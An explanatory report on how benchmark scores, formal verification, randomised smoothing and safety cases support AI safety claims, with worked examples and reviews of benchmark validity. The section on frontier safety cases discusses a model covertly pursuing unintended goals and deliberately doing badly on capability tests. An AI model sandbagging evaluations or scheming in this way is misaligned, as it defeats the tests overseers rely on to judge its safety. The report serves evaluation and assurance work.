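# Benchmark scores and formal proofs as evidence that an AI system is safe

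## What a test score and a formal proof each say about safety

Developers, auditors and regulators rely on two kinds of technical evidence when they call an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe. A benchmark score comes from running the system on a fixed collection of inputs and counting how often it misbehaves. A formal proof uses a mathematical description of the system to show, by logic, that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Benchmarks are more familiar. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them and describes benchmarking as the most common response to AI risk. Proofs have a longer history in aircraft controllers and medical devices, and their advocates hope for more from them than from benchmarks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, presents formal verification as a guarantee that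 AI systems and their supporting infrastructure "behave exactly as intended", but acknowledges that it cannot eliminate all risks.

A test score or formal proof matters only as support for a safety claim, which states that a particular system, in specified conditions, will not cause a specified harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. Suppose a factory mounts a camera above a robot arm. A classifier (a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list) labels each picture "person" or "clear", and the arm stops whenever the label is "person". The safety claim might be that, on this production line in its normal lighting, the arm will strike a worker no more than once in ten million hours of operation.

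### Benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring procedure, used to measure some safety-related behaviour. For the arm, the inputs could be 1,000 photographs of the work area, each with its correct label. The scorer is the part of a benchmark that turns a response into a safety judgement. In this example, it only compares the classifier's label with the correct one. Scoring a chatbot is harder, and the scorer is often a second language model, with its own instructions, scale and threshold, used to judge whether a reply to a harmful request counts as a refusal.

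Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the score as an average error over the test set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model under test, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. The score covers only $n$ inputs, but people usually want to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which is the average penalty over the whole population from which those inputs came. They therefore use the score as evidence about how the model performs on inputs that weren't tested.

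Inferring expected error from observed error requires assumptions that the scores themselves cannot supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general form of such an inference as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where a measurement $M$ together with assumptions $A$ yields an inference $I$. Three assumptions suffice here. The test data must be independent of the model, so the classifier must not, for instance, have been trained on the 1,000 photographs. The photographs must be independent draws from a single distribution, which nobody can test directly. And there must be enough of them. Weaker assumptions sometimes work, but they usually require a larger sample.

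### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system (a mathematical description, such as the equations of a neural network) satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. The specification is the precise statement of that property and set. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, one on the inputs and one on the outputs. For the arm, the input condition could be "every image that differs from this photograph of a worker by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels at each pixel", and the output condition could be "the label is 'person'".

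This specification is an instance of local robustness, the property that a classifier's answer does not change for any input within a stated distance of one given input. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, put the task of proving such properties in one line:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{C},\; h(x) > 0$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the permitted inputs. For a classifier, $h(x)$ is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. If $h(x)$ is positive for every $x$ in $\mathcal{C}$, the classifier always chooses the correct label on those inputs.

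A verifier is the program that attempts the proof. It returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown", which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1, −1 and 0. A "violated" result comes with a counterexample, an input within the specified set for which the property fails, such as a slightly darkened photograph of the worker that the classifier labels "clear".

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, so a sound verifier never returns "proved" when such a darkened photograph exists. It is complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a photograph around which the classifier is stable. Either quality is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete. For safety, unsoundness is worse because it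 produces false assurance, while incompleteness only leaves a question open.

A system can score perfectly on 1,000 images and still fail on the next one. A proof covers every case in its set, so a single counterexample would refute it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes verification as mathematical certainty "for all possible cases within a given model", but warns that the guarantees are only as good as the model. Benchmarks have an advantage here because they run the actual software, including its rounding errors, whereas a proof is about a mathematical object that is supposed to behave like the software.

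### One classifier, two results

Suppose the arm's classifier labels all 1,000 test photographs correctly, and a sound verifier has proved it locally robust within 2 brightness levels around 100 of them. If each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels in colour, it consists of 3,072 numbers. Each number can take up to five values, from two below the original to two above, so each proof covers up to $5^{3072}$ images, roughly a 1 followed by 2,147 zeros. No test programme could run through them all, but nearly all of them would look like the original photograph to a human eye.

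A classifier can label all 1,000 test photographs correctly and still mislabel a picture two brightness levels away from one of them. Neural networks do make such errors, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes their vulnerability to small, carefully designed changes of input as well known. The proof covers only the surroundings of 100 photographs, so a classifier could satisfy it while mislabelling the other 900. Stability also does not guarantee correctness. A classifier that answers "clear" to every image is stable around every photograph, but it would never stop the arm.

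If the classifier is right about 100 photographs and stable around them, it is right throughout those 100 neighbourhoods, provided that a shift of two brightness levels never changes whether a person is in the picture. Kaulen and colleagues use two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share around which it is provably robust. Here clean accuracy is 100% and certified accuracy is at least 10%. Certified accuracy could be higher, since the verifier may have run out of time on the other 900 photographs or may not have been run on them. In experiments on two sets of small images, Kaulen and colleagues also found that, among the best networks, higher certified accuracy came with lower clean accuracy. When a developer reports an improvement in certified accuracy, the network may therefore be making more mistakes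 on unaltered images.

Neither number shows that the system is safe. A worker crouching behind a pallet at dusk may not appear in any of the 1,000 photographs or 100 neighbourhoods. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that network designers are typically interested in more than one neighbourhood and would ideally like to know about all the "relevant" ones. Even knowing about all of them would not establish the safety claim, which is about blows to workers per hour of operation and so also depends on the camera, the brakes, the speed of the arm and where people stand.

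### From a score to a harm

Someone who cites a benchmark score in support of a safety claim is making a series of inferences:

**score → property measured → behaviour in deployment → harm**

The first step is to treat the score as a measure of some property, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Yu and colleagues call the usual arrangement a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because designers turn an abstract idea of safety into a list of prompts, then reduce the responses to a number. In many benchmarks, that number reflects the original idea poorly. According to the same review, the typical reporting mistake is to treat resistance to specific prompts as safety in general.

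The second step applies the property to actual use, where the mix of inputs changes. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older language model from Anthropic. It refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of queries, and requests involving hate or toxicity about 0.14%. Multiplying each failure rate by its prevalence gives roughly 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate and toxicity. The estimated exposure therefore differs sixfold between the categories, compared with a twofold difference in failure rates on the benchmark. This estimate assumes that the model fails on real requests as often as on the benchmark's requests.

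Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the score relates to that harm.

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the inference from a benchmark score into finer steps: to new inputs of the same kind, to other benchmarks, to the task in general, and finally to a decision. They attach conditions to each step. Following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one can be enough to invalidate the conclusion.

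Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds a less obvious difficulty. Someone may have enough evidence to infer B from A, and enough to infer C from B, but not enough to infer C from A, because "B" meant different things in the two studies. For example, one study might test a language model on questions about legal texts that the examiner supplies, and another might test lawyers reviewing memos from a product that searches for its own sources. Both concern "legal work", but the first study's conclusion is about a model alone, while the second starts with a product and a lawyer, so the first conclusion can't serve as a premise for the second. Reynolds recalls a practical case in which vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them, and a later evaluation measured hallucinations on more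 than 17% of queries.

### From a proof to a harm

The corresponding series for a proof is:

**verifier's answer → truth about the mathematical model → truth about the running program → harm in the world**

The first step is safe if the verifier is sound. But a verifier that is sound in theory can have errors in its code, and Zhou and colleagues found that several leading verifiers reported properties as proved when counterexamples existed. The second step can fail even if the verifier has no errors, because proofs usually concern a network that calculates with full precision, while a deployed network may do its arithmetic differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this difference to construct networks that mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

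The last step has been written about the longest. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack after its radar signals reflected off the rising moon. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof that the system's program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. A program works from a model of its surroundings, and a correctness proof relates the program to that model. Smith thought no theory existed for how the model relates to the world. The designers of the warning system had not anticipated a reflection from the moon, so a proof about their model would have missed it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software accidents, makes a similar argument in a column quoted by egdaylight, a historian of computing. She says that verification shows only that two formal models are consistent, and that nearly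 all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers write a "world model", a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and prove the safety property relative to that model. They prefer this to testing alone because testing relies on the assumption that test inputs resemble those in deployment. For example, a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only until human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

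Unlike a proof about pixels, a proof of this kind could be about harm itself. Under the definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Smith's argument applies fully to this demanding requirement, since a model is useful precisely because it leaves things out. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach does put the assumptions about the world in writing, so someone can check them for omissions such as the missing moon.

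### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Educators faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. People use a school examination score to draw a conclusion about a pupil, and then act on that conclusion. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity applies to the meaning someone gives to the scores and to any action that follows from it. He wrote, "Validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such". Scores depend on who takes the test and in what setting, as well as on the questions, so evidence for one interpretation of them may do little to support another.

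Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with long, difficult reading passages. Poor readers get scores that understate their knowledge, but the same scores may predict performance well in work that requires both knowledge and reading.

In this report, validity means how well evidence and reasoning support a particular interpretation of a result. Construct validity is the narrower question of whether a test measures what people say it measures, for example whether a "harmlessness" score reflects harmlessness or only a habit of refusing.

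Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large benchmark for sorting photographs, using the original procedure. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. ImageNet scores are therefore good evidence that one model classifies photographs better than another, but poor evidence of how often a model will misclassify new photographs. The ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but someone checking a safety claim with a maximum failure rate needs the error rate itself.

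Some people reject Messick's account and treat validity as a property of the test itself. On their causal account, a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure causes the scores, much as heat causes the reading on a thermometer. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary, with the causal account covering what validity is and Messick's covering how to establish it. Messick's matters more to a person deciding whether to accept a safety claim, because it requires somebody to state the claim before defending the test.

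Benchmark designers can help by stating which interpretations of a score they are prepared to defend. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) presents 18 test items on whether language models can tell a command from a quotation of one. Reynolds offers them as a way to diagnose faults in test items, scoring rules, evaluators and particular model configurations. Reynolds expressly excludes using them to certify a system for deployment, rank vendors or compute a general safety score, each of which would need its own evidence.

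Messick was writing about scores, but his point also applies to proofs. A verifier's proof that the arm's classifier is robust around 100 photographs is excellent support for the claim "in the mathematical model, no change of two brightness levels will flip these labels". It is weak support for "the arm's vision is reliable", and weaker still for "the arm will not hit anyone". The theorem is equally true whichever claim it is used to support. Smith thought the usual vocabulary encouraged people to slide from the first claim to the last, and objected to the name "verification" itself because a program "proven correct" may still fail to do what its owners intend.

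## Stating the safety claim and choosing tests, proofs or both

The slide that Smith objected to is easier to catch when a developer writes down the safety claim before collecting evidence. "The model is safe" is inadequate because no test result or theorem could contradict it. Evidence can bear on the claim only once it specifies five things: which version of the system, which inputs and users, which harm, how often the harm may happen (a rate, or never), and how confident the developer is that the rest of the claim is true.

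Large developers also leave these details unspecified. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument as outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the document, so the reviewers supplied their own definition (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident). They also wanted to know how long the claim was supposed to stay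 true, since developers were working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

A safety claim that gives a harm rate should state whether the rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, an older language model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a response worse than a standard refusal for four of the prompts. Users receive individual responses, but the published figures give only a rate per prompt, and the rate per response can't be calculated from them. Kaur also points out that a stricter scorer or a more skilled attacker raises the harm rate, so the claim has to name the scorer and the kind of attacker as well.

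People also confuse the rate in a safety claim with confidence in the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the developer to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose sunny forecasts have come true 19 times in 20. That record supports 95% confidence in the forecast. In the same way, "fewer than 1 in 1,000" is part of a safety claim, and "95% confident" is a judgement about that claim. A developer can often increase its confidence by making a weaker claim.

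### Two invented cases

Case A is invented. A company offers the public an assistant built on a large language model. Testers sent it 520 harmful requests, and the scorer found no harmful answer. The company's first draft read "the assistant is safe". A version that evidence could support or contradict would be:

> Version 4.1 of the assistant, with its standard instructions and filters, gives harmful help in response to fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. This claim covers only requests of the kinds listed in the test plan, sent in English by members of the public as the first message of a conversation. A reply counts as harmful help if the scorer described in the plan rates it so. The confidence level is 95%.

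Rewriting the claim shows that it does not cover long conversations or requests in Welsh. It also shows that the company has claimed too much, because an assistant that failed on exactly 1 in 1,000 requests would, more often than not, get through 520 without a failure.

Case B is also invented. A small neural network reads six sensor values in an aircraft and recommends a rate of climb or descent to the pilots. The manufacturer wants to claim that it never recommends a dangerous one:

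> For every combination of the six readings within the ranges listed in the specification, build 12 of the network recommends a vertical speed between −2,000 and +2,000 feet per minute.

A theorem is either true or false, so no percentage appears here. The manufacturer can still be wrong about the verifier, the installed software or the ranges, and the chance of such errors needs a separate estimate.

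### Grounds for the choice

Case B's property can be written in one line of mathematics. A scorer can judge examples of "harmful help", but nobody can write it as a formula over strings of text, which alone rules out a proof for case A. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, given by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library called Hypothesis, has a more extreme example. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to verify formally that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Somebody would first have to specify which sequences are harmful, and biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The speaker would rather put the effort into asking directly which harms are plausible and why.

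The choice between tests and proofs also depends on whether the claim concerns a failure rate or every input. If each of case B's six readings can take 1,000 distinguishable values, there are $10^{18}$ combinations, and a computer testing a million of them per second would need more than 30,000 years. A proof can cover them all, but it doesn't account for how often each occurs. When a verifier returns "violated", its single counterexample therefore doesn't show whether pilots would meet that failure daily or once a century.

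The network must also be small enough for the verifier to finish. The same speaker considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Aviation engineers work with much smaller networks. In the 2023 report *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings will last. They could check its stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended, but they still listed scalability as a problem.

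If somebody is trying to make the system fail, its worst behaviour matters more than its average. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that many defences against doctored images worked until somebody tried a stronger attack. A proof covers every input in its set, including the worst. Where no proof is possible, skilled attackers test a system better than a fixed list of prompts does. Kaur illustrates this with made-up rates. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against an unsafe model nine times in ten and against an acceptable model one time in ten. One failed campaign by that team is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed benchmark where the unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one half as often. If the attackers would succeed equally often against both models, their failure would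 give no evidence about which model they had attacked.

The more severe the possible harm, the more evidence of safety is needed. In Kaur's calculation, a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is safe, should ask for evidence that shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. Fixed benchmarks cannot provide evidence this strong for harms that are both catastrophic and very rare. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the practical limit and compares a model that has some harm rate with one that has half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result would not even double the odds that the model has the lower rate.

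| Kind of claim | Example | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable harm stays below a rate that is not tiny | Case A | Tests |
| One model does a certain harm less often than another on the same requests | Choosing between two assistants | Tests |
| A small network's output stays within limits for every input in a stated range | Case B | Proof |
| A classifier's label survives every small change to a given image | The camera above the robot arm | Proof if the network is small, randomised smoothing if it is large |
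| A component never breaks a precise rule, and the whole system rarely does harm | Case B's network in an aircraft in service | Both |
| A catastrophic harm stays below a rate too low for any feasible test | "It helps with a biological weapon less than once in ten million requests" | Neither |
| A harm that nobody can define exactly never happens | "The assistant never helps anyone do harm" | Neither |
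| The harm, the rate and the conditions are all missing | "The model is safe" | Neither, until someone rewrites it |

In practice, Case B needs both tests and a proof. Like the classifier that always answers "clear", a network that always recommended level flight would satisfy the proof, so the manufacturer must also test in a simulator whether the advice is good.

When neither method suits the claim, the developer can sometimes change the system. In case B, one line of ordinary code after the network could cut off any recommendation beyond the limits. The property would then be easy to prove however large the network, though advice within the limits could still be bad. Otherwise the developer needs other kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into seven families, which include expert judgement, records from real use and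 study of a model's internal mechanisms as well as tests and formal methods.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing lies between a test and a proof, and it works on classifiers too large for a verifier. Start with any classifier $f$ and an image $x$. Add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and record the label that $f$ gives to the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns whichever label $f$ is most likely to give to such copies. Let $p$ be the probability of that label. Cohen and colleagues proved that if $p$ is greater than one half, $g$ returns the same label for every image whose distance from $x$ is less than the certified radius

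$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel value by 163 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 5 levels each. The robot arm's photographs consist of 3,072 numbers, and shifting all of them by two levels moves a photograph a distance of 0.43, which is less than the radius. A smoothed classifier with this certificate would therefore keep its label throughout the neighbourhood that the verifier had to check in the earlier example.

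The reasoning behind the formula is short. If an attacker moves the image by some amount $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose the most from the move, given that it labels the original cloud correctly with probability $p$. It turns out to be one that splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even for that classifier, the probability of the original label is still

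$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

which exceeds one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The argument assumes nothing about the inside of $f$, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

The theorem is exact, but it requires $p$, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it by running the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image. If 90,000 of them are classified as "person", the true $p$ may be slightly below 0.9, so the procedure uses a lower confidence limit, here about 0.897, which reduces the certified radius to about 0.63. They set the limit so that there is at most a 0.1% chance that unlucky sampling puts it above the true $p$ and gives the certificate too large a radius. When the certificate is right, no change within the radius can alter the smoothed classifier's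 label, so the 0.1% is not an attacker's chance of success. Among 1,000 certificates issued at this setting, the expected number of wrong ones is at most one.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier $g$, not the original $f$, so it doesn't apply if a company installs $f$. Running $g$ means running $f$ many times for each decision, and the noise reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier labelled 67% of photographs correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 57% at $\sigma = 0.5$. The method is also hard to apply to case A, because two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word or being a small distance apart.

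### Safety cases and the adding of doubts

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and car makers and hospitals have since adopted it. The writer starts with a top claim, splits it into sub-claims that together imply it, and keeps splitting until evidence can support each one directly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues use the example of a claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. The claim holds if monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and engineers shut the system down within one more.

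For case B, the top claim could be that in service the network never recommends a vertical speed outside the limits. Suppose the manufacturer splits it in three and its engineers estimate a doubt for each part, meaning the probability that the sub-claim is false:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's answer "proved" is correct | A proof certificate, which is a record of the proof that a separate and simpler program can check | 1% |
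| The installed program gives the same outputs as the network in the proof | Comparison of the two on many inputs, and a review of the arithmetic | 5% |
| The six readings stay within their ranges in flight | Flight records | 10% |

The argument needs all three. By the union bound, a standard rule of probability, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

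$$P(\text{at least one sub-claim is false}) \le 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.16$$

The engineers must therefore allow for up to 16% doubt in the whole, although two of the three parts looked solid. The bound holds however the doubts are related. If they are independent, the total is 15.4%, and if the smaller doubts arise only in situations where the largest one does too, it is 10%. It reaches 16% when no two sub-claims can be false together. (Barrett, Fox and colleagues write that independence makes the sum exact, which is a slip.)

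Doubts add up quickly in longer arguments. Barrett and colleagues found that seven components of their cyberattack example would each need about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence overall, and those seven were a small part of the full case. They doubted that anyone could justify such high confidence in claims about future events.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding up the doubts about sub-claims, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends this for general use. Sub-claims sometimes support the same conclusion in different ways. If the manufacturer in case B proves that the outputs stay within the limits and also tests this in a simulator, the test should raise confidence, but adding its doubt to the total would lower confidence. Adding doubts is right for case B's table because every line there is necessary.

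Some engineers distrust such figures altogether, since the 1%, 5% and 10% are judgements that look like measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby give one example in favour of using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number would have exposed the disagreement. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather. Case B's figures are most useful for showing where to work next. Better flight records could remove up to ten percentage points of doubt, while a better verifier could remove only one.

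### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models began to publish arguments of this kind in 2025 and 2026. These arguments often use benchmarks to show that a model is unable to do something, so a low score counts in favour of safety. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, if misaligned, would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. Tests on substitute tasks indicated that the model lacked what it would need.

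The outside reviewers praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit and for publishing the tests. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment. A model that deliberately did badly on the tests would have produced the same scores, and DeepMind had not ruled this out. The reviewers thought that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision when nobody understands the system's inner workings.

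They also challenged the first branch by citing cases in which great harm needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike failure exceeds the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that stealth is necessary. Barrett and colleagues judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, though they acknowledged that DeepMind may have meant it only as research.

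Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that such arguments come too late. Developers typically build a model, test it and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test their products, but an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the case. A safety case written at the end risks becoming what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues connect this problem to a complaint by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad effects on reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Their reply is that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence collected during development.

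Some developers now make a separate safety argument for each risk. The speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes listing nine pathways to harm for a deployed model and writing a couple of pages on each, citing monitoring as part of the evidence. A section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argues that there is very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that section and found the survey's sample too small and its answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

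METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Its reviewers would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that when Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, the trust with the power to request an outside review had not asked for one.

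## Checking that a benchmark measures the safety property it names

In case A, the company sent its assistant 520 harmful requests and the scorer found no harmful answers. A dangerous assistant could also score zero if the requests were unlike anything a real user would send, or if the scorer missed most harmful answers. Construct validity is the extent to which the score reflects harmlessness, and an auditor can check it in five steps. The auditor checks whether anyone has defined the property, whether the test items represent it, whether the scorer detects it, whether the scores agree with other measures of the same property, and whether they differ from measures of other properties.

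An auditor can check the definition, the items and the scorer using the benchmark's documents and a few hundred hand-labelled answers. Comparing scores with other measures requires results from many models, so auditors mostly have to rely on published studies.

### The definition

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. The designers defined what they were measuring for 78% of the benchmarks, but 48% of the terms they defined had many possible meanings or no clear one. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had a contested definition or none. Only 8% of the benchmarks tested alignment, but Bean and colleagues single out that group for contested definitions and give "harmlessness" as an example.

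The review also found that only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and only 53% with any evidence of construct validity. Roughly two in five reused items from older benchmarks or human exams (the paper gives both 38% and 43%). Bean and colleagues recommend eight steps: defining the phenomenon, measuring nothing else, choosing representative items, acknowledging the limits of reused data, preparing for contamination (models may have seen the items in training), comparing models statistically, analysing the errors, and arguing explicitly for construct validity.

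Yu and colleagues found similar gaps in the 210 safety benchmarks they examined. Only 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Most (81%) tested only predefined, known risks, and only two benchmarks looked for unforeseen failures. Testing known risks is enough for case A, whose claim covers only the kinds of request listed in the test plan, but not for a claim of safety in general.

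Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks score safety only as a proportion of passes and fails, so a crude insult and usable help with a weapon each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for instance with earlier research or industry standards. The percentages in both reviews are approximate. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative, and agreement between two of Bean's reviewers reading the same paper averaged a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

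Case A's claim defines harmful help as any reply the scorer rates as harmful help. This definition is suspect because it makes it impossible for the scorer to be wrong. The public cares about help that hurts people, so the company also needs a definition written without reference to the scorer, with examples of borderline cases, such as explaining how a common scam works.

### The test items

A benchmark's test items are a sample of everything its designer could have asked, and the sample may not be representative. In Bean and colleagues' review, about one in eight benchmarks used only material that was easy to obtain, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well the model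 handles larger numbers. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks test a single exchange rather than a conversation.

Harmful requests written for a test can also be unrealistic. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that two widely used collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain far more openly incriminating wording than real wrongdoers use, so a model could score well by reacting to the wording. According to *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), collections that test for malicious code mix requests to write a harmful program with requests to explain how one works. A model that refuses the first kind but answers the second gets a middling score that doesn't describe how it handles either.

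Reading a benchmark's items takes little effort and can expose a basic mistake. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) preregistered a plan to test six leading models, including on a set of items meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras later realised that these items tested factual recall, added a real sycophancy benchmark, and kept the old items as a control with no safety content.

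The format of the questions can also affect the score. Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, measured safety was about 5 percentage points higher on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, and about 20 points higher on sycophancy. The two formats also used different scorers, so the gap can't be attributed to the options alone and doesn't mean that removing them made a model safer.

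Some evidence suggests that safety items measure something consistent. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing to six safety benchmarks. The method estimates how hard each item is and how sharply it distinguishes between test-takers. The estimates matched how models responded and made sense to a human reader. On some of the benchmarks, about 1% of the items were enough to place a model. However, a benchmark can give consistent results while measuring something other than the safety property it names.

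### The scorer

Scorers sometimes miss harmful answers and sometimes flag harmless ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of human raters on 596 answers. HarmBench's classifier, a model trained for this job, found 97% of the harmful answers, but 17% of the answers it flagged were harmless. The other three judges were small general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. They were usually right when they flagged an answer, but they found only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful answers.

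Errors of this size could completely change the result in case A. Suppose the assistant gave ten harmful answers out of 520, and the scorer detects each one independently with a probability of about 17%. The chance that it detects none is $0.826^{10}$, or about 15%. For the judge that detects 6%, the chance is about 54%, so the company would more likely than not report a perfect result. The HarmBench classifier errs the other way. Its published figures imply that it flagged about 16% of harmless answers. If the assistant's replies were as hard to judge as those in the study, the classifier could report about 80 failures for an assistant that never gave a harmful answer.

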